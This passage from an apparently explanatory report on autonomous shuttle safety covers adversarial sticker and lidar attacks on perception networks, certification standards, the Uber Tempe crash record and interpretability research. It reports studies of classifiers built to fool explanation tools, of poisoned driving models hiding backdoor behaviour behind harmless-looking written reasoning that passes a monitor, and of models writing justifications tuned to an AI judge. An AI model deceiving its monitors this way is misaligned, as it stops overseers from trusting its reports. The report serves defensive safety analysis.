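The low test speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a sticker has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in any given second, it hides the sign for the whole approach about 10 per cent of the time at 5 mph and about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph. The team drove slowly for safety, but a sticker that failed on the car-park roof might work at road speeds.

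The results for false signs are more worrying. In the recalculated laboratory tests, SIB's appearing attack succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the network and 64.2 per cent of the time as a transfer attack, compared with 45.1 and 12.4 per cent for its hiding attack. The tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks, so they provide little reassurance about appearing attacks, which memory makes easier.

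The same trade-off applies to the shuttle, which takes about 7 seconds to cover 50 metres at full speed. If the shuttle stores a sign after detecting it for one second, a sticker with a 90 per cent chance of hiding a stop sign in each second succeeds in about half of all approaches. A poster with a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken for a sign in each second also succeeds about half the time.

### Testing with known attacks

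The shuttle's engineers could run all the published attacks against their network and report that every one failed. That would be useful, since an attacker will probably try those attacks first. But the engineers couldn't generalize from this result to future attacks, as they could from a random sample of street pictures to other pictures from the same streets, because published attacks are not a random sample of future ones.

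The record of defences is discouraging. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences and got round all of them. The designers had generally tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and works around it, but they had not tried hard enough or had not thought of the right attack. A manufacturer testing its own product has even less incentive to find the attack that breaks it, so the shuttle's builders should pay an independent team and give it full knowledge of the network. If that team cannot break the network, its failure is much better evidence of resilience than the failure of three sticker designs from 2018 to 2022, though still not proof.

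### Randomised smoothing

A mathematical certificate can rule out every attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Verifiers can provide one for small networks. For larger networks, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave a firm mathematical basis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and asks the network to label them all. The most common label wins. Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies get the label "stop sign". Then no change to the original picture can alter the winning label if the size of the change is less than

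R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a normal distribution to lie below it. For p = 0.99, it is 2.33.

The reasoning starts from the least favourable network possible. If all possible pictures are points in a space, this network has a flat boundary between those it calls "stop sign" and those it does not. When 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the "stop sign" side, the original picture must lie 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. An attacker must move the picture at least that far to tie the vote. Cohen and his co-authors proved that no other shape of boundary lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change.

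With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is

0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

A sticker that changes 2,000 pixel values by 0.5 each has size

√(2,000 × 0.5²) ≈ 22,

nearly 40 times the radius. The certificate has nothing to offer against this sticker. If an attacker spread a change of size 0.58 evenly over a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each value would move by only 0.0015, less than half of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit picture can represent.

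More noise would increase the radius but also hide the sign. A radius of 22 at the same p would need noise with a standard deviation of about 9.5, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognisable. More agreement among the copies would not help much either. If all of 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the engineers could conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of only 0.95. The shuttle would also have no time to label 100,000 copies of each frame.

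Randomised smoothing is therefore sound, but it addresses a problem that matters little at the roadside. It would be relevant against an intruder who alters the camera data by tiny amounts, but such an intruder has no reason to keep the changes tiny except to avoid detection by a person or another program.

### Certificates against stickers

Other certificates limit the area an attacker can change but allow any change within it, which is much closer to what a sticker does. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a leading example, covers part of the picture with a blank mask, records the network's label, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one hides the whole sticker. If the labels differ, the method adds a second mask and uses a fixed rule to choose a label. If the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair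 of masks, the method returns the correct label whatever the attacker prints on the sticker.

On a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method could guarantee the right label for 62.1 per cent of pictures against one square sticker covering 2 per cent of the image. Without a sticker, it labelled 83.9 per cent correctly, so the protection only slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. On a stop sign 75 centimetres wide that just fills the picture, such a sticker would be about 11 centimetres across.

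This guarantee is much more relevant to the shuttle, but it holds only under narrow conditions. The engineers have to state the sticker's maximum size in advance, and an attacker can use a larger sticker or add a second one. No certificate of this type can cover a poster over the whole sign, because no unaltered part of the sign remains to identify it by. The method also assumes that the software has already found the sign and only needs to label it. Finding a pedestrian in a busy street is harder, and the pedestrian may already be partly hidden.

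### Cross-checks between sensors

The shuttle has sources of information that a sticker cannot alter. One is its map of permanent signs, which lets it stop at a mapped junction even if the camera misses the stop sign. This largely removes the threat from hiding attacks on permanent signs. Temporary signs at roadworks are not on the map, and an appearing attack could imitate one. The builders can program the shuttle to ignore unmapped signs unless obeying them would slow it down. A false sign could then delay the passengers but not make the shuttle speed past a school.

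To detect pedestrians, the shuttle can compare camera and lidar data. A person printed on a poster has the wrong shape in the lidar data, and false lidar points have no matching object in the camera image. The builders must decide what the shuttle does when the two sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian but only one to stop the shuttle. If it brakes only when both agree, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by deceiving either one. For a slow vehicle, braking on either warning is clearly the better choice, although a vandal with a laser could then keep the shuttle from running.

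One object may also be able to deceive both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed solid shapes that driving software failed to detect even when it combined data from the two sensors. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and in simulation it caused a collision in every run with an industry-grade driving program. They also 3D-printed such an object and recorded it with real sensors. Although the camera and lidar were separate, the networks that interpreted their data had similar weaknesses. A rule that brakes for any solid group of lidar points, without classifying them, should be harder to fool this way because the object is still solid.

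Roadside sensors could provide another check, since the shuttle's loop is only three kilometres long. Bagchi and colleagues describe systems in which such sensors track objects and radio the results to vehicles, so that a vehicle can respond to things it cannot see. A sticker or laser aimed at the shuttle would not affect a camera on a lamp post. But the shuttle would then have to trust the roadside equipment and the radio link, which an attacker could also target. Bagchi and colleagues also stress that each vehicle still needs dependable perception of its own because wireless connections fail.

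### Rating attacks under ISO/SAE 21434

The shuttle's builders cannot defend equally against every attack, so they must set priorities. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, describes a threat analysis and risk assessment for doing this. Engineers list what they need to protect, describe how an attack could cause harm, and rate the harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They then rate how feasible the attack is, combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

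One method in the standard rates feasibility by adding up points for five factors, with more points for whatever makes an attack harder. On the standard's example scale, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility and 25 or more means very low. The following scores for three attacks on the shuttle are illustrative:

| Factor | Stickers on a sign | Purpose-built lidar attack | Lidar attack with a device on sale |
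|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 | Competent user: 3 |
| Knowledge of the shuttle | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Custom-made: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 11 | 41 | 11 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

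If a successful attack could kill someone, its impact is severe. The standard's example matrix then gives a risk value of 5 to the stickers, 2 to the purpose-built lidar attack and 5 to the same lidar attack once someone sells a ready-made device. The lidar attack's rating rises from nearly the lowest to the highest even though the shuttle has not changed. A threat analysis can therefore go out of date in a way that a metal fatigue calculation does not, and the standard calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring for new threats and weaknesses after they sell the vehicle.

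The points are rough judgements. Two competent teams could easily disagree about whether a sticker attack takes a week or six months, and that 16-point difference would move the attack from high to low feasibility. The NDSS study helps with such judgements because it suggests that copying a published attack is easy but making it work on a particular unknown car is not. A team that gives every sticker the maximum risk may therefore overestimate the risk to the camera and neglect something worse.

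UN Regulation 155 legally requires this kind of work in the countries that apply it. Before an authority can approve a vehicle type, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is valid for at most three years. For each type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against those identified, and test whether the protection works. After approval, it must monitor attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year. The regulation does not require ISO/SAE 21434, but manufacturers commonly use the standard to meet it.

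An annex to the regulation lists threats that every assessment must consider. It concentrates on servers, communication links, software updates and the vehicle's own data and code, and it includes forged satellite messages. Stickers on a road sign involve no break-in or forged message, so they are covered mainly by a general requirement to consider any other relevant risk. A careless manufacturer could work through the whole list without considering them.

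### EASA's security objectives

In aviation, EASA is more explicit about attacks on learned components. Its 2024 concept paper contains three objectives:

- IS-01 asks developers to identify the information security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. EASA names evasion attacks, in which small changes to the input cause large changes in the output, along with poisoning and oracle attacks.
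- IS-02 asks them to document how they will reduce these risks. EASA points them to a list of protective measures from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
- IS-03 asks them to show that the measures work well enough to bring the risks down to an acceptable level.

The last objective is the hardest to meet. EASA suggests combining analysis, security-focused robustness testing, and reviews. For a camera-based network, the testing would largely consist of trying known attacks, and the analysis might include certificates that cover only small changes to the input. EASA's admission that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases applies here as much as to poisoning. The agency adds that a machine-learning system's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology.

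EASA (2026) opened the draft of the next issue for comment until 12 August. The draft adds further AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, and extends the guidance to systems that operate with nobody present. In its announcement, EASA mentions no newly proven protection against attacks. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, explains that developers must always carry out the security assessment in full, while the depth of other work depends on how critical the system is and how much authority it has. This is sensible because an attacker may reach a critical component through a minor one.

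None of this guidance is binding yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the agency's first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people, closed in March, and that EASA had yet to respond in September. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard that covers poisoning, also covers adversarial inputs and is due for publication on 12 January 2027. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure works, which developers would need for an objective like IS-03.

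EASA suggests that authorities ask how operators detect and manage cyber threats to systems already in service. The shuttle's operator could do this by recording every disagreement between the camera and the map. A dirty lens might explain one missed stop sign, but five misses in a row at the same junction would be a good reason to send someone to inspect the sign.

### Whether attacks belong in a safety calculation

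Some engineers argue that a safety calculation cannot include attacks. The calculation combines failure rates, which describe events that happen at random under stable conditions. Attackers choose when to act and change their methods when a defence succeeds, so there is no stable rate to measure. These engineers would limit the calculation to faults and accidents and deal with attacks in a separate security process.

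Some attacks, such as satellite spoofing, happen often enough to be counted, but past counts can mislead once attackers adapt. Bagchi and colleagues describe how Ukraine's power grid withstood the first attacks of the war surprisingly well. In 2024 and 2025, attackers who had learned from the earlier defences hit several parts of the system at once and reduced it to about a third of its pre-invasion generating capacity. An estimate of the grid's reliability based on the first year of attacks would have been far too high.

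Engineers can do useful calculations without knowing how often attacks will happen, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The simplest approach is to assume that an attack on any one sensor succeeds, and to check that the shuttle still avoids a serious collision. Aviation has a similar rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If hiding a pedestrian from the lidar is enough to make the shuttle hit her, the design fails the check, however few people own suitable lasers.

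Engineers can also work backwards from the harm they are prepared to accept. Suppose they accept at most one serious collision caused by an attack in 10 million hours of service. If one attempt in 50 gets past all the defences, attempts can occur no more than once in 200,000 hours, or once in 55 years at ten hours a day. A shuttle in a town centre, where bored teenagers may interfere with it, will probably be attacked more often than that. If the engineers expect one serious attempt a year, at most one in about 2,700 may succeed. Even without knowing the true rate of attacks, they can conclude that a defence that works 98 per cent of the time is far too weak.

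This calculation has a weakness of its own, because it treats an attempt as a single event. A sticker stays on the sign until someone removes it. Suppose it hides a stop sign from the network on every lap, there is always a car crossing at the junction, and an independent safeguard stops the shuttle in time 98 per cent of the time. If the laps are independent, the chance of at least one collision over a day of 60 laps is

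1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70 per cent.

The chance falls to about 11 per cent if staff remove the sticker within an hour, after six laps, and to 2 per cent if the shuttle suspends service after the first disagreement between the camera and the map.

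## Interpretability: explaining decisions to engineers, operators and investigators

Suppose the shuttle misses the same stop sign five times, and someone inspects the sign and finds it clean. The engineers then have to look for the cause in the software, and how much they can learn depends on how interpretable it is. Three other terms each matter to a different audience, though people often treat them as synonyms for interpretability.

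| Notion | Meaning | Who mainly needs it, and when | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand why the model produces its outputs | Engineers, before release | Whether to retrain or redesign the detector |
| Explainability | The system, or a separate tool, accounts for an output in a form its audience can use | A remote operator, during the journey | Whether to override the shuttle |
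| Transparency | Outsiders can find out what the system is for, what data trained it and where its limits lie | Authorities and buyers, before approval or purchase | Whether to accept it for this use |
| Traceability | Records connect an output to the inputs, software version, data and requirements behind it | Investigators, after a crash | What to change, and in which vehicles |

A system can have one of these properties without the others. If the shuttle's builders published every weight and training picture, the detector would be transparent, but a reader still wouldn't know why it missed the sign. A log that linked each command to a camera frame and a software version would make the shuttle traceable, but it wouldn't explain the missed sign either.

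Explanations can also be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it. If the shuttle announces "stopping for a pedestrian" every time it stops, passengers will believe it, even when it has stopped for a litter bin.

### EASA's explainability objectives

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA uses "explainability" for nearly all of this and divides it by audience. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, and has nine objectives:

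| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List who needs explanations, apart from end users, and what expertise they have |
| EXP-02 | State what each group needs the explanations for |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods of explanation |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain |
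| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the expected performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve them |

Only EXP-03 requires methods that explain the model or its outputs. EASA lists examples, including heat maps, but calls them illustrative and sets no minimum standard of faithfulness. Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-09 concern confidence, monitoring and recording, and a developer could meet them all with a network that nobody understands.

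These six are still useful. A confidence of 55 per cent doesn't explain why the detector is unsure, but the planner can respond to it by slowing the shuttle down. The confidence has to be calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the detections with 90 per cent confidence are right. If only 70 per cent are, the shuttle will drive with too little caution.

Operational explainability has its own objectives, which start at EXP-10 and cover five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Explanations have to be clear, and relevant enough for the user to judge whether the system's action is appropriate. The developer has to match the amount of detail to the task and the user's expertise, and decide when each explanation appears. For example, a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage should tell the crew first, because the action changes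 how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations.

The need for operational explanations grows with the system's authority until Level 3B, EASA's category for full autonomy, where it disappears because there is no end user. The shuttle would be Level 3B if it ran entirely alone, and Level 3A if a remote operator could override it. EASA expects explanations for engineers and investigators to be necessary at every level.

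The June 2026 draft seems to change little about explainability. EASA's (2026) announcement mentions no revision of the explainability objectives, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability. According to the same blog post, EASA treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. If engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, they can at least show that it arose under conditions the system was built for. This is a weak substitute, since the Uber test car in Tempe was on a mapped route, on a dry road and within its 45 mph limit when it killed Elaine Herzberg.

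### What the Uber data recorded

The Tempe investigators had roughly the kind of record that EXP-09 describes. Uber gave the NTSB a full data set for the car's 39 minutes on public roads, including how the software classified Herzberg at each moment and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
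| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time. The software failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's label. It needed that history to calculate movement, so after most label changes it treated her as stationary. If a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in.

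The record also shows how late a correct prediction could have come and still saved her. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 20 m/s, about 45 mph, the car would cover 25.7 metres in that time and slow to 15.1 m/s. The total stopping distance is then

25.7 + 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 42 metres.

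At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the woman. It could still have stopped, but the software had classified her as a bicycle and expected her to stay in the next lane.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

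Investigators could find the rule that turned changing labels into a fatal prediction without having to look inside a neural network, though they may never have learned why the software took a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle. Uber then changed the software to keep the tracking history. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own assessment, and the company could make it only because the record was detailed enough to test a repair against.

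### What an end-to-end network would have left

An end-to-end network turns camera and lidar data directly into steering and braking commands, without a separate step for labelling objects and predicting their paths. If such a network had driven the Uber car, the investigators would have had the sensor data, the commands and the network's weights. They would have seen that the car didn't brake, but they would have had no list of object labels to suggest why.

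They could still have experimented by replaying the last six seconds with the same weights and hardware, changing one thing at a time, such as removing the bicycle or painting a crosswalk under Herzberg's feet. If the network braked in 95 per cent of the replays with a crosswalk and 10 per cent of those without, they would have found a learned habit much like the rule in Uber's software. In some ways this is better evidence than a log, because it tests a cause directly. But each replay tests only a change that someone thought to make. To correct the habit, the engineers would have to add training pictures, retrain the network and run the replays again, because there is no line of code to change.

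Such experiments depend on the recorded inputs. If the shuttle has four cameras that each take ten one-megabyte pictures a second, they produce 144 gigabytes an hour. Keeping only the last ten minutes takes 24 gigabytes, which is easy to store.

Developers can also train an end-to-end network to output a list of objects alongside its commands. Investigators would find the list familiar and reassuring, but it would explain a braking command only if the command depended on it.

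### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the output. In the simplest version, a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "pedestrian" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Engineers can be somewhat reassured if the brightest area is on the person's legs, but they may have found a problem if it is on the crosswalk.

The map can mislead even when the calculation is correct. Take a detector that responds to either a head or a pair of legs:

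score = 1 − ReLU(1 − head − legs),

where "head" and "legs" are 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. If both are visible, the score is 1, and it stays at 1 after a small change to either. The map is therefore dark over the entire person, although hiding both parts would reduce the score to 0.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. Maps from simple derivatives did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same while the upper layers were randomized. These maps showed the outlines of objects, much as an edge-detection program does without any training.

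Another test is to cover the brightest pixels and see whether the network's accuracy falls. A fall is hard to interpret because the network has never seen pictures with grey patches. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by training a new network on the covered pictures. If the important pixels were gone, the new network should have done badly. With many popular methods, it did no worse than when they covered pixels at random.

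### Concept probes and surrogate models

A concept probe tests whether a network's internal values contain information about a concept that people can name, such as "crosswalk". Engineers collect pictures with and without crosswalks, record the values in one layer, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains information about crosswalks, but the network may not use it.

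Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of whether the network uses a concept. They calculated the share of pictures in which the network's score would rise if its internal values moved slightly in the concept's direction. Suppose the "crosswalk" direction raises the pedestrian score in 180 of 200 pictures of pedestrians, while directions derived from random pictures do so in about 100. The shuttle's detector has then probably learned to rely on crosswalks, and its engineers can confirm this by editing the crosswalks out of the pictures. They would not discover a dependence on carnival costumes this way unless someone thought to test for it.

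A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, builds a surrogate for a single decision. To explain how a neural network classified an image, it hides random patches of the image, records the network's score each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each patch's weight represents its influence on the score. Engineers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the network's.

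A surrogate can closely match the model on the altered pictures and still give a false account of its decision on the original. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that detected the artificial inputs these methods generate and discriminated by race only on real ones. A supplier could hide a problem in the same way, so assessors shouldn't rely on surrogates alone when they don't trust the supplier.

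### Models that are interpretable by design

Some models, such as a short list of braking rules, need no separate explanation because people can follow the calculation itself. Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to extend this idea to pictures in *This Looks Like That*. Their network compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures and adds up the similarities. It might label a shape a pedestrian because parts of the shape resemble two stored pairs of legs and a shoulder. These comparisons determine the label, but an ordinary network calculates the similarities, and people may not understand why it scores two patches as similar.

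An explicit list of objects between the detector and the planner makes the planner easier to verify and also provides much of the benefit of interpretability. If the planner uses only this list, every braking decision has a readable cause, even though the detector remains a black box. The Uber software had this structure, which is why its record was so informative.

### Written reasoning from driving models

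Many vision-language-action models write what looks like an explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they plan a path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, points out that a planned path alone does not show that the written reasoning produced it.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models by editing their reasoning. They kept the camera images the same, changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" or deleted the text, and measured how far the planned path moved on average. Any change of wording can move the path slightly, so they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked the cameras. Separately, they checked whether the path planned with unedited reasoning ended on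 the side the model had named.

| Model | Path change: reasoning deleted | Path change: decision rewritten | Path change: cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | about 0 | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | about 0 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

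AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with meaningless filler moved its path by 0.44 metres, more than rewriting the decision did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning, but rewriting the decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated reasoning, even though changing that reasoning had little effect on the path. Its inputs include a driving instruction, which could determine both. A match is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason determined the path.

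Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side stated in its reasoning in 46 per cent of cases, no better than chance. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because a car that nudges left round a parked lorry on a right-hand bend can correctly end up on the right. But among the 155 paths, the median endpoint for those with "left" in the reasoning was only a centimetre from the median for those with "right", so the stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the car would go.

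The team also edited the images to remove the object the model had given as its reason. The model's new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is encouraging, but its new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the reasoning described.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) and the tests by Manalu and colleagues both indicate that the text is not the main cause of the path, but their results differ on whether it has any effect at all. *CausalDriveBench* injected contradictory reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, and the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had camera data or data on its own recent motion. It reports no measurable influence of the reasoning on Alpamayo-1.5, the model that responded most consistently to changes of meaning in the tests by Manalu and colleagues.

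Training can make the reasons fit the actions better. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons inconsistent with their actions. A model trained for faithfulness had the highest consistency but lost about 5 per cent in path accuracy. That loss would be well worth accepting if the actions now followed the reasons. However, another AI model judged consistency by comparing the reasons with the actions, so a driving model could score well by learning to write justifications that better fit its actions.

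*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the written reasoning with the planned path during the journey. This would help catch a shuttle whose reasoning is to stop but whose path accelerates. But the paper also cites evidence that a poisoned model can act on its backdoor while producing harmless-looking reasons, which could well match the path and so pass the check. Written reasoning may also disappear, because it is slow to produce and some developers are moving it into the network's internal values, where people can't read it.

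### Whether explanations help operators

A faithful explanation is still unhelpful if the operator has no time to read it. At 25 km/h, the shuttle travels about 28 metres in the four seconds it takes to read a 15-word sentence, and it needs only 8 metres to stop. A remote operator therefore cannot use written explanations in an emergency. They may help when the shuttle has stopped and the operator must decide whether to let it drive round a parked van.

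The content of an explanation also matters. Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, put people in a driving simulator whose car sometimes braked by itself. Participants drove poorly when they heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") and better when they heard only why ("Obstacle ahead"). Those who heard both drove most safely but felt more negatively about the car.

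Explanations can encourage people to accept bad advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and led to no better decisions than showing only the system's confidence.

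Understanding how a model works doesn't ensure that people will notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at catching its large errors, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them.

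However, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations helped when they made checking much easier than doing the task alone. Their participants had to find the way out of a maze, and a highlighted route is quick to check. Similarly, the shuttle's operator could check a camera picture with a box round the supposed obstacle at a glance, but would have to take a paragraph about the shuttle's priorities on trust.

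None of these participants were trained remote operators, so the size of the effects may not carry over to people who are. The experiments do show the need to measure acceptance of right and dangerous proposals separately. Suppose an operator reviews 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are dangerous. Without explanations, he accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the dangerous ones, and so makes 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, he makes 81 + 5 = 86 correct decisions, but approves five dangerous proposals instead of four.

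EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little. Developers are already building tools meant to help. Ryan describes a cockpit program that compares options for the crew, and its maker intends the program's reasoning to be traceable. Trials of such tools should include many cases in which the advice is wrong.

### Should certification require interpretability?

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. The argument for requiring interpretability for certification has four premises: testing cannot exclude unintended behaviour, explanations can reveal it, the explanations are faithful, and assessors can act on what they learn.

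This limit of testing applies to human pilots too. No examiner can inspect a pilot's neurons, and authorities license pilots based on training, tests and experience. People's explanations of their own choices can also be unreliable. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

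The usual reply is that examiners know how people fail. They can assume that a pilot who recognises a person in a coat will also recognise one in a carnival costume, but they cannot assume this about a network. A network's fault is also present in every copy, whereas pilots make mistakes individually. Because of these differences, I would not want to certify the shuttle on a driving test. But they show only that a network needs more evidence than a pilot does, and that evidence could come from a runtime monitor or millions of miles on the road.

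A strict requirement to understand a system's internal mechanisms in causal terms would also force an authority to ban large neural networks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, state that people cannot interpret the mechanisms of these networks in that way. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, keeping its cars off the road for this reason would have led to about 840 more injury crashes, assuming people had driven the same distance instead.

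Explanations sometimes reveal unintended behaviour. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted it after seeing its answers, but only 3 still did after seeing which parts of the pictures it relied on. Snow is easy to spot, however. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on misleading cues and tested whether explanations exposed them (*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if it was something like a slight blur. Some heat maps also suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

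An explanation that exposes a fault is much more useful than one that reveals none, because engineers can check a suspected fault by editing the images and running the network again. Heat maps that look normal are only weak evidence that the network has no fault.

The premise that explanations are faithful is the weakest, given the results for heat maps and written reasoning. Rudin (2019) accepts this criticism in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, and argues that developers should use a model people can follow from the start. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model and would make it unnecessary. If a surrogate is right only 90 per cent of the time, users cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. Rudin also argues that using an interpretable model often does not reduce accuracy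 when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities.

This is convincing for the shuttle's planner, which decides on a speed from distances, speeds and types of object, but much less so for the detector, which starts from millions of pixel values. The network that compares picture parts nearly matched ordinary networks at identifying bird species and car models, but identifying one bird in a photograph is far easier than detecting objects at a crowded crossing in the rain.

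Even a faithful explanation is useful to an assessor only if it can change the decision. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanations to structural inspection, since both examine the reasons for good performance as well as the performance itself, but an assessor has no formula for judging what an explanation reveals. An inspector who finds a crack in a wing can calculate how fast it will grow and ground the aircraft if the crack is too long. EXP-03 gives no pass mark for an assessor who finds that 15 per cent of a heat map's brightness lies on the pavement.

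The assessor could instead set requirements with a clear pass or fail. The planner must use only the list of objects, which reviewers can check in the code. The shuttle must record that list, its predictions and the raw sensor data, which reviewers can check by reconstructing a test drive from the recording alone. If the builders cite the written reasoning as evidence of safety, they must show that changing a stated reason changes the path. On present results, a builder relying on one of the four driving models would find the last requirement very hard to meet.

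## Certification: the safety case and how regulators judge it

By this stage the shuttle's builders may have a proof about the planner, a record of test drives, a runtime monitor, signed weights and a report from a team that tried to fool the cameras. An authority still has to decide whether this is enough to let passengers board. The builders use a safety case to explain how these items together support the claim that the shuttle is safe enough.

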